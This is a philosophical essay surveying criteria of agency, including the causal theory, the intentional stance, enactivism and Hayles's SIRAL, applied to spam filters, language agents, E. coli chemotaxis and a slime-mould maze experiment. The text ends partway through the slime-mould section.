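# Are AI systems that select and reshape their inputs agents?

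## What the question asks and which criteria are on offer

In philosophy, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity (Markus Schlosser, *Agency*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019). This definition leaves the main question open, because philosophers disagree about what acting requires. They want to distinguish what a person does, such as kicking a ball, from what merely happens to her, such as her leg kicking when a doctor taps the tendon below her knee.

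Some living and artificial systems select what affects them and change it before they respond, and it is unclear whether they are agents. A spam filter turns each message into a score and lets only some messages through. A bacterium responds to a handful of the chemicals around it and converts their concentrations into internal signals that alter how it swims. A language agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that runs in a loop with tools and a memory, so that its outputs cause actions, such as a web search, whose results become its next inputs. All three select and transform their inputs, but most people would not call the spam filter an agent, and they disagree about the other two. So selecting and transforming inputs cannot be enough for agency, and a criterion of agency must include something more.

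### Four kinds of input selection

Input selection is any process by which a system lets some of the available information affect it more than the rest. The term covers four rather different processes.

Fixed filtering applies the same rule to every input. A kitchen sieve holds back lumps, the human ear does not register a dog whistle, and some spam filters work from a list of blocked addresses.

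Input-dependent weighting means that the input itself determines how much each of its parts counts. For example, a conference phone with several microphones turns up whichever one is picking up speech and turns down the others, without anyone setting the balance in advance.

Choosing the next observation means acting to get information that would not otherwise have come. For example, a cook who briefly opens the oven door to look at a cake learns about the cake without changing it.

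Changing the source of later inputs goes further than selecting among the inputs available. Someone looking out of the kitchen window can choose which birds to watch, but hanging up a feeder changes which birds there are to see.

In this last kind of case, a system can affect its later inputs without acting in order to affect them. A spam filter changes the mail it later receives, because spammers reword their messages to get past it, but nothing in the filter works towards that change. Much of the disagreement between the criteria is about what separates having such an effect from acting to produce it.

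### What a language model does

Several of the harder cases involve language models. A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks that the software represents as numbers. Given some text, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. After "She poured the tea into the", the token "cup" gets a high probability, "pot" a lower one and "Thursday" almost none. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the lengthened text. Producing a page of prose takes many hundreds of these steps.

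The probabilities come from training. Engineers run the model on an enormous amount of text, and at each point an automatic procedure compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next. The procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, so that the right token would have scored a little higher. Further training follows. In *Interrogating artificial agency*, the philosopher Hong Yu Wong (2025) says that ChatGPT was trained by supervised learning, in which the model imitates examples, and then by reinforcement learning, in which human judgements of its answers serve as a reward. After training, the internal numbers stay fixed in ordinary use.

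The contents of the context window vary from one use to the next. The window holds a limited amount of text and other data that the model can take into account when it produces its next output. A chatbot can follow a conversation because the software feeds the earlier turns back in each time. A document outside the window affects the answer only through whatever the model retained of it from training. Changing the window's contents therefore changes what the model responds to. A bare language model only weights what is already in the window, whereas a language agent's outputs help determine what enters it next.

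### Agency, cognition and consciousness

Deciding whether a system is an agent does not by itself settle whether it thinks or feels. Cognition is processing that interprets information in a context and guides flexible behaviour, and on some accounts it needs neither a brain nor consciousness. Consciousness is experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee or stub a toe.

Agency can plausibly exist without conscious awareness. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) take the bacterium as their model of basic agency. It steers towards nutrients and away from harm, and they see no need to suppose that it is aware of anything. People, too, can act without attending to their reasons. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the example of a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste. He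 held that the cook acts intentionally even if the thought never becomes conscious, provided that the cook would have reasoned that way had he been aware of it.

Agency without cognition is possible on one biological account that Wong discusses, which ascribes an organism's basic self-maintenance to its metabolism and reserves cognition for what a nervous system adds. List (2025) reports in *Can AI systems have free will?* that the philosopher Luciano Floridi takes a similar view of current AI systems, holding that they display a new form of agency without human-like intelligence. Cognition without agency is less certain. A translation program interprets words in light of their neighbours, and someone could grant it cognition while denying that it ever does anything. But Wong points out that when people reason and abstract, they are performing mental acts, so a system that really reasoned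 might be an agent for that reason. One can at least imagine consciousness without agency, in a creature that felt heat and cold but could do nothing about either.

Engineering vocabulary obscures the question. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook defines AI as the study of agents that receive percepts from the environment and perform actions, where an agent is anything that implements a function from sequences of percepts to actions. A thermostat is an agent by that definition. The definition works well for organising a textbook, but as Wong observes, Russell and Norvig assume without argument that artificial systems can act. Calling a software design a "language agent" likewise doesn't show that it can act. Researchers also compare models on "agency benchmarks", but Wong objects that these consist of tasks, such as planning, that people ordinarily describe in the language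 of agency, and that a good score gives no independent reason to think the system is an agent.

Wong also distinguishes the question of whether a system is an agent at all from the question of whether a particular piece of its behaviour is its own action or something that happened to it. Discussions of AI tend to treat these as one question. Philosophers have mostly worked on the second, because their examples were healthy adults, whose ability to act nobody doubted. With bacteria and software, the first question is open and has to come first, although answering it requires some idea of what the system's actions would be.

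### Acting on beliefs, desires and intentions

According to the causal theory of action, an event is an action when the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action calls this possibly the most widespread and accepted theory of intentional action.

Suppose a man comes home in the dark. He wants to see, believes that the switch will turn on the light, and intends to flick it, and these states cause his finger to move. The belief and the desire also make sense of the movement from his point of view, which is what it means to say that he acted for a reason. If the light also alerts a burglar, he alerted the burglar unintentionally, but this still counts as his action because it derives from one that he intended.

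The qualification "in the right way" is needed to rule out cases like Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and intends to loosen his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his hand slips open. His intention caused exactly the movement he intended, yet he did not perform it. Philosophers have not agreed on how to spell out the qualification. One proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* credit to Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop, requires the movement to be sensitive to the intention, so that a different intention would have led to a correspondingly different movement. The climber fails that test because nerves would have opened his hand in much the same way whatever the details of his plan.

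For simple organisms and machines, the most important objection is that the account requires too much. Some creatures seem to act without having intentions, or even states that represent the world as being a certain way. Defenders reply that the account was only meant to describe intentional agency, which is one central kind, and that it is compatible with more basic kinds.

sound as far as it goes, but it has a price. If the theory covers only one kind of agency, then a system that fails it may still be an agent of another kind, and a "no" from this criterion settles less than it appears to.

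Whether any machine counts as an agent on the causal theory depends on what it takes to have a belief. Most defenders of the theory are realists about mental states, who hold that a system has beliefs only if it has the right internal states with the right content. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents can meet a wide range of such accounts, because they store their plans and observations as English sentences that guide what they do. It concedes that they may not have beliefs on a stricter view, which defines mental states by the roles that scientific psychology finds for them in humans. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that these systems have the intentionality or agency that people ascribe to them. Part of its case is that words can refer to things without the system that produces them meaning anything by them, just as a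 railway timetable is about trains but has no beliefs about them. That is a reason not to infer beliefs from fluent text, but a weaker objection to the argument in *AI Wellbeing*, which relies on how stored sentences guide behaviour.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The design stance ignores the make-up and assumes that the thing will work as designed, so anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. It works out which beliefs the thing ought to have given its situation and which desires it ought to have given its purpose,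 then predicts that it will do whatever furthers those desires given those beliefs. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense.

One of his rules, which bears directly on input selection, is to credit a system with the truths that its experience has made available and that are relevant to its interests. People in a room, for example, do not normally know the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, although they could easily count. Someone who takes the stance therefore already expects a believer to select according to what it wants.

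Dennett's intentional stance works on clams and chess computers, and he allows that it works to a small extent even on a thermostat. He admits that a lectern might also be treated as a rational being that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. He answers that the stance gains us nothing here, because everybody already knew what the lectern would do and made up the beliefs to fit. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, a "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different stimuli. No single chemical explanation covers just those episodes, but the explanation that the animal wants food does. A thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism each time, so attributing desires to it unifies nothing that the mechanism doesn't already unify.

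A deeper objection is that all this makes agency depend on the observer. In a version that Dennett credits to Robert Nozick, Martians with unlimited skill in physics could predict every human movement particle by particle, without appealing to beliefs or desires. This seems to imply that people would not be believers from the Martian point of view. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors by any of countless finger movements and vibrations of the vocal cords, and the market responds in the same way to all of them. Someone who tracks only the particles misses that pattern, which exists whether or not anyone looks for it. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is a matter of fact. List, who expects many readers to find even this too dependent on interpreters, shifts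 the emphasis from prediction to explanation by asking whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent.

Applied to AI, the intentional stance makes agency a matter of degree. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) counts a system as an agent to the extent that mental terms describe it usefully. He treats this as roughly equivalent to adapting robustly, across many environments, to achieve coherent goals. A program that only plays Go adapts well, but within a narrow environment. Language models handle a far wider range of situations, but irrelevant features of a prompt can disrupt their performance, which makes it harder to ascribe steady goals to them. Formosa and colleagues object that the goals of such systems are more apparent than real, because designers specified them in advance. This objection assumes a different view of agency, on which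 it matters whose goals they are. On Dennett's criterion, the origin of a goal is irrelevant because it makes no difference to how well ascribing that goal predicts the system's behavior.

### Five further criteria

The other criteria on offer need only a sentence each at this point.

- On the enactive account, an agent is a system that maintains itself as something distinct from its surroundings, has norms of its own, and is the source of its interaction with those surroundings.
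- SIRAL, a set of criteria for cognition from the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, requires sensing, interpreting, responding flexibly, anticipating and learning.
- Selection for action is the idea that attention consists in picking out some of the available information in order to guide what one does.
- The causal definition identifies agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions had different effects on the world.
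- Active inference is a theory on which an agent chooses actions by how far it expects them to reduce its uncertainty and bring about the outcomes it prefers.

### Testing by behaviour and by internal organisation

A criterion can be applied in two ways, which Wong compares to the methods of a physiologist and a field biologist. The physiologist starts from clear cases of agents, finds out what in their make-up enables them to act, and looks for the same organisation elsewhere. The field biologist, on meeting an unknown species, has only its behaviour to go on and asks whether that behaviour makes sense without agency. The enactive account requires the physiologist's method, while the intentional stance suits the field biologist's. On a realist reading of the causal theory, behaviour is evidence of agency, but whether a system is an agent depends on its internal processes.

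Looking for a familiar architecture risks chauvinism, since quite different architectures may also support agency. If we go by behaviour instead, we risk seeing agents everywhere. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people geometrical shapes in motion, and viewers readily described what the shapes were trying to do.

The classic case in which the two approaches disagree is a machine that the philosopher Ned Block invented for this purpose in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It concerns intelligence, but the argument carries over to agency. Programmers go through every conversation that two parties could type in an hour, a vast but finite number, and keep those in which the second party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores these conversations. When someone types a sentence, it finds the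 conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each reply, it searches again for conversations that match everything so far. It can respond sensibly to anything anyone types for the full hour, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit it displays belongs to the programmers.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because even ten reasonable continuations per word would give 10^100 different strings after a hundred words, and the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Dennett argues that rich behaviour severely limits what can be inside a system. The control unit of a simple thermostat could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in it is specifically about heat. If it also had eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it could fill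 far fewer other roles. In practice, then, varied and appropriate behaviour is good evidence about internal organisation. Block's machine still shows that behaviour is not the same thing as intelligence, because a definition has to work for imaginary cases as well as real ones.

Block's argument also does not require a thinker to work as humans do, so it is less chauvinist than it may look. He would call a Martian intelligent even if its mind ran on different principles. He rules out only one kind of process, and he admits that he cannot say much about the "richness" it lacks. The case does not count directly against language models, because they produce sentences that no programmer wrote down. Block says that a machine equipped to learn and solve problems would have an intelligence of its own.

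Wong's worked example is ChatGPT, an existing system on which the two approaches give different results. In one experiment Wong cites, judges identified GPT-4 as human 54% of the time and real humans as human 67% of the time, which is close to passing a behavioural test. The evidence from the model's internal organisation is mixed. Reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs sensitive to what they are good for, which might amount to having goals. But Wong took weak results on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that test abstraction, as a sign that the general ability did not rest on the more specific abilities that support it in people. That evidence is now weaker, because later models, beginning with OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, scored far higher on the first version of the puzzles. Wong's other reason for doubt has held up better. Researchers know how they train these models, but they do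 not understand well how the trained architecture produces the abilities they observe.

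## A bacterium that follows a chemical gradient

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, finds food by swimming towards higher concentrations of certain chemicals, and it swims away from some harmful ones by the same means. Biologists call this chemotaxis. They know most of the molecules involved and what each of them does, so we can ask whether the cell is an agent without guessing at its internal organisation.

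### How the cell climbs a gradient

*E. coli* has five to eight rotary motors, each of which turns a long filament (Micali and Endres, *Bacterial chemotaxis*, 2015). When the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments push the cell forward in a fairly straight "run". When some of them reverse, the cell "tumbles" and ends up facing in a random direction. A run normally lasts about a second, ten times as long as a tumble, according to *The Baffling Intelligence of a Single Cell*. The cell cannot steer; it can only delay the next tumble while conditions are improving. Runs in good directions therefore last longer than runs in bad ones, so the cell drifts up the gradient.

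The cell detects an improvement by comparing the current concentration around it with that of a few seconds ago. This requires two processes that run at different speeds.

The fast process carries the signal from the receptors to the motors in a fraction of a second. Receptors in the cell's membrane control an enzyme, CheA, which attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY. Phosphorylated CheY makes the motors more likely to reverse. When an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, the level of phosphorylated CheY falls, and the run continues. Another enzyme, CheZ, constantly removes the phosphate from CheY, so an old signal fades quickly.

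On its own, this chain would be much too weak. Suppose extra aspartate raises the occupancy of the receptors by 0.1%. Phosphorylated CheY should then fall by at most 0.1%. The motors respond steeply to CheY, but on early estimates the fall would still change the share of time they spend turning in one direction by only about 0.002, roughly a fiftieth of the change needed to be useful. The receptors provide part of the missing amplification because they sit in clusters and influence their neighbours, so one binding event affects many of them.

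The slow process, methylation, resets the receptors' sensitivity over seconds to minutes. A rise in the attractant concentration *c* lowers the receptors' activity *a*, while a rise in *m*, the number of methyl groups (small chemical tags) on the receptors, raises it. The enzyme CheR adds methyl groups, mainly to inactive receptors, and the enzyme CheB removes them, mainly from active ones. So *m* changes at the rate R(*a*) − B(*a*), where the rate of addition R falls as activity rises and the rate of removal B grows. The two rates are equal at only one level of activity, so at any concentration *m* keeps changing until activity returns to that level, or close to it.

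When the cell swims into water with more aspartate, it tumbles less almost at once. Over the next few seconds methylation increases to compensate, and unless the concentration keeps rising, the cell returns to its usual tumbling rate even though there is now more food around it. The methyl groups act as a short-term memory because their number reflects the concentration a few seconds earlier.

### Which kinds of input selection this involves

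The cell filters its inputs in a fixed way, since it has receptors for some chemicals and none for most others. How it weights them, though, depends on its recent input. A given concentration of aspartate may suppress tumbling or have no effect, depending on what the cell has just swum through. People's eyes adjust to brightness in a similar way when they walk out of a cinema into daylight.

Where in the chain this rescaling happens affects how much energy the cell uses. *Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (2021) compares the real arrangement with a plausible alternative that would adapt at the motors instead of at the receptors. In the alternative, the cell would have to use ATP, the molecule that supplies its energy, to send a signal for every binding event. Because the real cell adapts at the receptors, it removes the steady background before transmission and uses ATP only to signal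 changes.

Swimming also changes what the cell samples next. *Feedback Between Motion and Sensation Provides Nonlinear Boost in Run-and-tumble Navigation* (2016) analyses this as positive feedback, in which a run up the gradient raises the concentration the cell senses, which suppresses tumbling and prolongs the run. It is less clear that the cell chooses its next observation, as the cook does by opening the oven door. The cell has to move in order to observe, because it compares concentrations over time and would detect no change if it stayed still in a steady gradient. But the same movement that lets it detect whether it is getting closer to food also takes it there, and nothing in the pathway selects movements for the information they would bring.

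*E. coli* even changes the source of its later inputs. The University of Utah's *An overview of E. coli chemotaxis* describes a plate of soft agar, a jelly with water-filled tunnels that the cells can swim through. The agar contains the amino acids serine and aspartate, and the growing cells eat the serine first. Their eating creates gradients, which they follow outwards. After about eight hours, the colony has an outer ring of cells following serine and an inner ring following aspartate. But the gradients are a by-product of feeding. Like the spam filter that leads spammers to reword their messages, the cells affect their later inputs without acting in order to do so.

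### The three enactive conditions

On the enactive account, agency and mind arise from a living system's activity of keeping itself going. The account builds on the idea of autopoiesis, or self-production, which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the 1970s. A cell is a network of chemical reactions that makes and repairs its own components, including the membrane that holds the network together. The philosopher Evan Thompson (2011) describes living beings as "sense-making beings", whose surroundings acquire significance through how they live in them, as sugar is food only for organisms that can eat it.

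In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turn this idea into a test. They start from a description they expect few people to dispute, that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. From this they derive three conditions that they consider individually necessary and jointly sufficient for agency.

**Individuality** means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. An observer can draw a boundary around anything, such as a desk with its lamp and papers, and call it a system. But if an agent's boundary always depended on an observer, that observer would also be an agent and need another observer, without end. Some systems must therefore define themselves. Barandiaran and colleagues look for a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one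 other, and would run down if isolated from the rest. *E. coli* meets this condition because its metabolism builds the membrane, and without the membrane the molecules of the metabolism would drift apart.

**Interactional asymmetry** means that the system is a source of its interaction with its surroundings and doesn't merely undergo it. It is tempting to define this by asking who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still doing something. Nor do statistical measures of influence help much. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it obey the same physics nearly all the way down, and the difference lies in a split second at the edge. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on a weaker idea, modulation, which they express in three equations:

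- dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)
- dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)
- Δp = H(S), over some interval T, where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E the state of the environment, and Q the set of conditions under which they interact. The first two equations are symmetrical because the system and environment affect each other. The asymmetry comes from the third equation, in which the system's state changes some of the conditions, p. The diver's muscles change one such condition, contact with the ground, and gravity then pulls the diver down. In *E. coli*, the level of phosphorylated CheY changes which way the motors turn, and so whether the cell keeps swimming or stops to reorient.

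**Normativity** means that the system regulates its interaction according to its own norms, so it can succeed or fail. A planet lacks normativity because it cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the person's own body, but it isn't an action, because it isn't regulated by any norm of hers. A living cell's norms come from what Barandiaran and colleagues call precariousness, which means that the cell, unlike a rock, falls apart unless it keeps working. Some circumstances are therefore good or bad for the cell itself, whatever anyone else thinks of them. *E. coli* meets the normativity condition because its swimming helps to supply the metabolism that maintains the cell, including the motors it swims with.

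The cases that Barandiaran and colleagues go through show how the conditions come apart.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the exchange benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
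| Bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On this definition, whether a system is an agent depends on the interaction. The same cell can be an agent when it swims but not when water seeps through its membrane.

### Why a thermostat fails

A thermostat responds to its surroundings and acts on them. The points Barandiaran and colleagues make about clocks, robots and goals fixed from outside apply directly to it.

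A thermostat fails the individuality condition because its parts do not keep one another in existence. The metal strip and the switch remain intact even when the thermostat is off for months. The system could be just the box on the wall, or it could include the boiler and radiators, depending on what somebody wants to explain. The thermostat also fails the normativity condition because a person chooses the target temperature, and the thermostat is not harmed if the house gets too cold for the people in it.

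Interactional asymmetry is harder to judge. The thermostat switches the boiler on, which looks like modulation, but one could equally describe a symmetrical loop in which the air bends the strip and the strip, through the boiler, warms the air. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often decides what counts as changing a condition and what is just another variable in the loop. They also treat individuality as a precondition of the other two criteria, so on a strict reading the thermostat fails all three, as the gas does. But the admission matters beyond this case, because their account was supposed to work without an observer's choices. McGann (2014), in *Situated Agency*, discusses the broader question of whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or only something people ascribe to them.

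Engineers call the cell's methylation loop integral feedback, and many industrial temperature controllers work on the same principle, so this mechanism does not explain why the cell passes and the thermostat fails. If the bacterium is an agent, it is because of the larger organisation the loop belongs to.

That raises a difficulty for the bacterium too. In the laboratory, *E. coli* climbs gradients of methyl-aspartate, which it cannot use as food, because the substance binds to its aspartate receptor. Yet the entry in the table is for chemotaxis that depends on metabolism, and Barandiaran and colleagues insist that an agent acts as a whole and is not driven by a local module. In their view, a subsystem that follows a fixed rule regardless of the state of the rest of the organism is external to the agent's own norms. Much of the pathway described above looks like such a subsystem.

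They can answer that the chemotaxis machinery is specialised but still influenced by the metabolism, and can only run because the metabolism supplies it. The methyl-aspartate case also helps them in one respect, because it clearly shows how the cell can get something wrong. But they list among their unsolved problems the status of reflexes, which benefit the organism while operating independently of the rest of it. *E. coli* clearly meets the individuality condition. The case that it regulates its swimming by its own norms is weaker than a plain "yes" suggests, and depends on how closely a particular response is tied to the state of the whole cell.

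### Detecting only what matters

The enactive conditions explain little about how a cell registers some differences and ignores others. Fields and Levin (2020), in *How Do Living Systems Create Meaning?*, address this by examining what detection requires. To register a change, a system needs an internal standard for comparison, which they call a reference frame. The resting level of receptor activity in *E. coli* can serve as an example, since activity above or below that level alters the cell's tumbling. The system detects a difference when at least one component of its internal record changes or, in their terms, when at least one bit flips.

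Maintaining such a standard takes energy. Hayles's *Modes of Cognition* quotes Fields and Levin, who hold that every reference frame consumes free energy from the environment, gives off waste heat and needs its own share of the organism's metabolism. They argue that organisms do not waste energy on information they cannot act on, so "only meaningful differences are detectable". The organism's internal dynamics determine which distinctions it can draw, and which of those are worth drawing depends on its environment.

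*Thermodynamic costs of information processing in sensory adaptation* (2014) independently supports the claim that monitoring takes energy. It calculates that the minimum energy a sensor needs to detect a change is proportional to the amount of information it processes, and that for *E. coli* this minimum is a sizeable part of the energy the cell actually uses.

The step from energy use to meaning is weaker. Detection requires energy, but physics doesn't prevent a cell from using energy to detect something useless. Only natural selection works against that, and it does so imperfectly. Methyl-aspartate is again a counterexample if "meaningful" means beneficial, since the cell detects it and gains nothing. If "meaningful" only means that the difference changes what the cell does, then the claim is true of *E. coli* but uninformative, because the cell's detector is connected to its motors. Hayles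 accepts the claim for bacteria but denies it for more complex animals, because cats investigate things of no immediate use to them and, in her experience, cows do too.

A cell can also fail to detect molecules that would have been useful to it. Molecules reach the receptors at random, which limits how accurately even a perfect cell could measure a concentration. Howard Berg and Edward Purcell worked out such limits in the 1970s, and *E. coli* was widely thought to come close to them. Mattingly and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, tested this by comparing the information available from arriving molecules with the information encoded by signalling inside single cells. The cells encoded far less than was available. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026), a commentary on the work, describes them as wasting most of the sensory information they receive.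 This doesn't refute Fields and Levin, because a cell uses no resources to process a signal it never encodes. But better information about the gradient would let a cell climb it faster, so at least some of what *E. coli* loses would have been useful.

Reference frames do not separate the bacterium from the thermostat either, because a thermostat has an internal standard, its set point, and registers departures from it. Levin would probably accept this. *Goals go all the way down* (2025), on the blog Footnotes2Plato, reports an exchange with the anthropologist Terrence Deacon in which Levin doubts that there is a sharp line between the living and the non-living. He holds that any system capable of error is already guided by a norm. The enactive reply is that a thermostat with a jammed switch fails by its owner's standard, whereas a cell that swims into poison fails by a standard that its own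 survival sets.

### Must an agent be alive?

Barandiaran and colleagues answer that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. The interdependent processes in their definition could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or habits. A smoking habit, for instance, sustains itself because each cigarette strengthens the disposition to light the next, and the disposition fades without practice. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, likewise notes that the three conditions don't mention being alive, and argues that groups could be autonomous agents, as could combinations of people and machines. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) appeal to these same conditions, not to the absence of life, when they deny in *Transforming Agency* that language models are autonomous agents.

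The definition includes *E. coli* but excludes a candle flame. A flame melts the wax that feeds it, and the melting, evaporation and burning all depend on one another, so it arguably satisfies the individuality condition. But the definition also requires a system to alter its interaction with its surroundings in ways that help to maintain it. *E. coli* does this by changing how it moves when conditions worsen, whereas the flame does nothing different when the wax runs low.

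A robot vacuum cleaner's motor and casing would stay intact if it never returned to its dock to recharge, so its docking only resembles self-maintenance. A robot that gathered its own fuel and continually rebuilt its worn parts, and that would fall to pieces if it stopped, could be an agent under the 2009 definition. Having been designed by engineers would not disqualify it, since the bacterium did not design its own metabolism either. However, the robot's norms would now have to depend on what it needed to continue existing.

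Some enactivists would require more than mutual dependence among fragile processes. They would say a system must also use its energy to rebuild the structures that channel that energy, as a cell rebuilds its enzymes and membrane. A robot that only changed its own batteries would fail this test, because its frame and circuits would come from elsewhere. A robot that rebuilt all its parts would pass, but many people might then be willing to call it alive, and the dispute would be more about the word "life" than about agency.

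### Self-maintenance or natural selection

Another view derives norms from evolutionary history. A frog snaps at small dark spots because the spots its ancestors saw were usually flies, and eating flies helped them to survive and reproduce. On this view the spot means "fly", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. Similarly, the bacterium's receptor evolved because the things that bound to it were usually worth swimming towards, so the cell makes a mistake when it follows an imitation such as methyl-aspartate. This conclusion does not require showing that the response depends on the current state of the metabolism, which was the weak point of the enactive verdict.

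A drawback of the evolutionary view is that it makes a system's norms depend on its past. Suppose chemists assembled a cell that was identical to an *E. coli*, molecule for molecule, but had no ancestors. It would swim up the same gradients and starve in the same conditions, but on the evolutionary view nothing it did could count as a success or a failure. Barandiaran and colleagues consider this the wrong result because they want norms to follow from what the agent is now. Norms based on self-maintenance also apply to the simple protocells that researchers build in the laboratory, which have no evolutionary history.

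Natural selection better explains behaviour that doesn't serve an organism's own survival. *The Physics of Life* (2025) lists growth and replication alongside staying alive among the goals intrinsic to organisms. A bacterium that divides does not obviously maintain itself, since one cell has become two. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies as a result. Selection easily explains both behaviours, because they helped to spread the genes behind them.

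Enactivists can reply that an organism may have more than one kind of norm. Barandiaran and colleagues describe organisms as nested systems with several levels of self-maintenance, including a social one, and the bee's sting may help to maintain the colony. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency from self-sustaining protocells up to human autonomy. The reply works better for the bee than for the dividing bacterium, which has no colony that depends on its division in the same way. For *E. coli*, it seems more plausible that the two accounts answer different questions. Selection explains why the cell has receptors for aspartate, and self-maintenance explains why finding aspartate now matters to this cell.

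## Slime moulds and plants that appear to learn

A bacterium's need to stay alive can explain why food matters to it, but all organisms have such needs, including those that never learn. Other criteria start from what a system does with information. In *Unthought* (2017), Hayles defined cognition as "a process that interprets information within contexts that connect it with meaning", which she intends to cover organisms without brains.

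That definition leaves open what counts as interpreting, so she later listed five features, abbreviated as SIRAL, that a living organism's behaviour must display to be cognitive.

- **Sensing** means receiving information from the environment. Many insects see ultraviolet light, for example, which guides them to the flowers they pollinate.
- **Interpreting** means processing that information before responding to it. A frog's eye does not send the brain a copy of the light falling on it, but a signal that the eye has already organised.
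- **Responding flexibly** means having more than one possible response. Hatching looks automatic, but the biologist Karen Warkentin found that tree frog embryos hatch early when a snake attacks, and she saw some burst out of eggs that a snake already had in its mouth.
- **Anticipating** means preparing for what has not happened yet. The Cornish mallow turns its leaves at night towards the place where the sun will rise, and continues to do so for a few days if someone keeps it in the dark.
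- **Learning** means changing one's behaviour because of earlier experience, as a dog does when it burns its nose on a stove and keeps away from then on.

### Selection, error and adaptation

Hayles asks whether a set of criteria is useful, and does not claim that this one is the only right set. For her, a useful set must separate cognition from adaptation, by which she means an inflexible, automatic response that evolution has built in. It should also exclude devices that only keep something steady by feedback, such as thermostats.

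For Hayles, to interpret something is to select one option among several, and whoever selects can select wrongly. Someone who hears a noise at night and thinks it is the cat may be mistaken, because it could be a burglar. Where there is no selection, she sees only a chain of causes, which she classes as adaptation.

The most workable reading of "selection" is that an organism selects its response if it would have responded differently to the same stimulus in other circumstances or after a different past, which experiments can test. The possibility of error is a poor test of selection because a fixed response can also go wrong. *E. coli*, for example, swims towards useless methyl-aspartate without considering alternatives. Selection also cannot mean an exception to cause and effect, since chemistry drives a slime mould as much as it drives a candle flame.

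Hayles takes her example of a response that is not cognitive from the physiologist Eduard Pflüger, who in 1853 removed the brains of frogs and put filter paper soaked in acetic acid on their bellies. Each frog tried to wipe the acid away with a leg, and if Pflüger cut off that leg, the frog used the other one. Hayles grants that the frogs sensed the acid, interpreted the information and responded, but she denies that they were cognitive because she finds no flexibility, anticipation or learning in what they did. She adds that this does not show that cognition always requires a brain, because frogs evolved to think with brains and can't think without them, whereas plants never depended on one.

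The example is less clear than she suggests. Switching to the other leg looks like flexibility, since the frog reaches the same result by a different movement when the first becomes impossible. The experiment as she describes it also included no training, so it could not have revealed learning. And if the frogs did interpret the information, then by her own account they selected among options, which should count as cognition. In practice, her verdict depends much more on flexibility and learning than on interpretation.

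Meeting all five criteria would not be enough to make a system an agent in the philosophical sense. *Unthought* reserves the word "actor" for things capable of cognition and uses "agent" for material forces and objects. On that usage, a tree is an actor and a landslide is an agent, though most philosophers of action would deny that a landslide does anything. Hayles's "actor" is therefore closer to what philosophers mean by an agent, but she bases it on cognition and offers no separate account of acting. She has since used these terms more loosely. In *When We Became Posthuman*, an interview with Damiani (2025), she describes agency as distributed across "cognitive assemblages", her term for collectives that can include people, other organisms and AI systems.

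### A slime mould that avoids its own trail

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei, and it can spread across a laboratory dish. Its body consists of small units that pulse faster near food and more slowly near light or salt. The fluid inside the cell flows towards the faster units. As the slime mould crawls, it leaves behind a thick mat of transparent slime. *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments* (Reid, Latty and colleagues, 2012) tested whether the organism uses this slime to avoid places it has already been.

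Reid and colleagues first put slime moulds at the base of a Y-shaped maze with identical food at the end of each arm. One arm carried old slime and the other was clean. Of 40 slime moulds, 39 took the clean arm. When both arms carried slime, the slime moulds still went ahead and showed no preference. They conclude that the avoidance is a choice, because it disappears when there is no unexplored ground.

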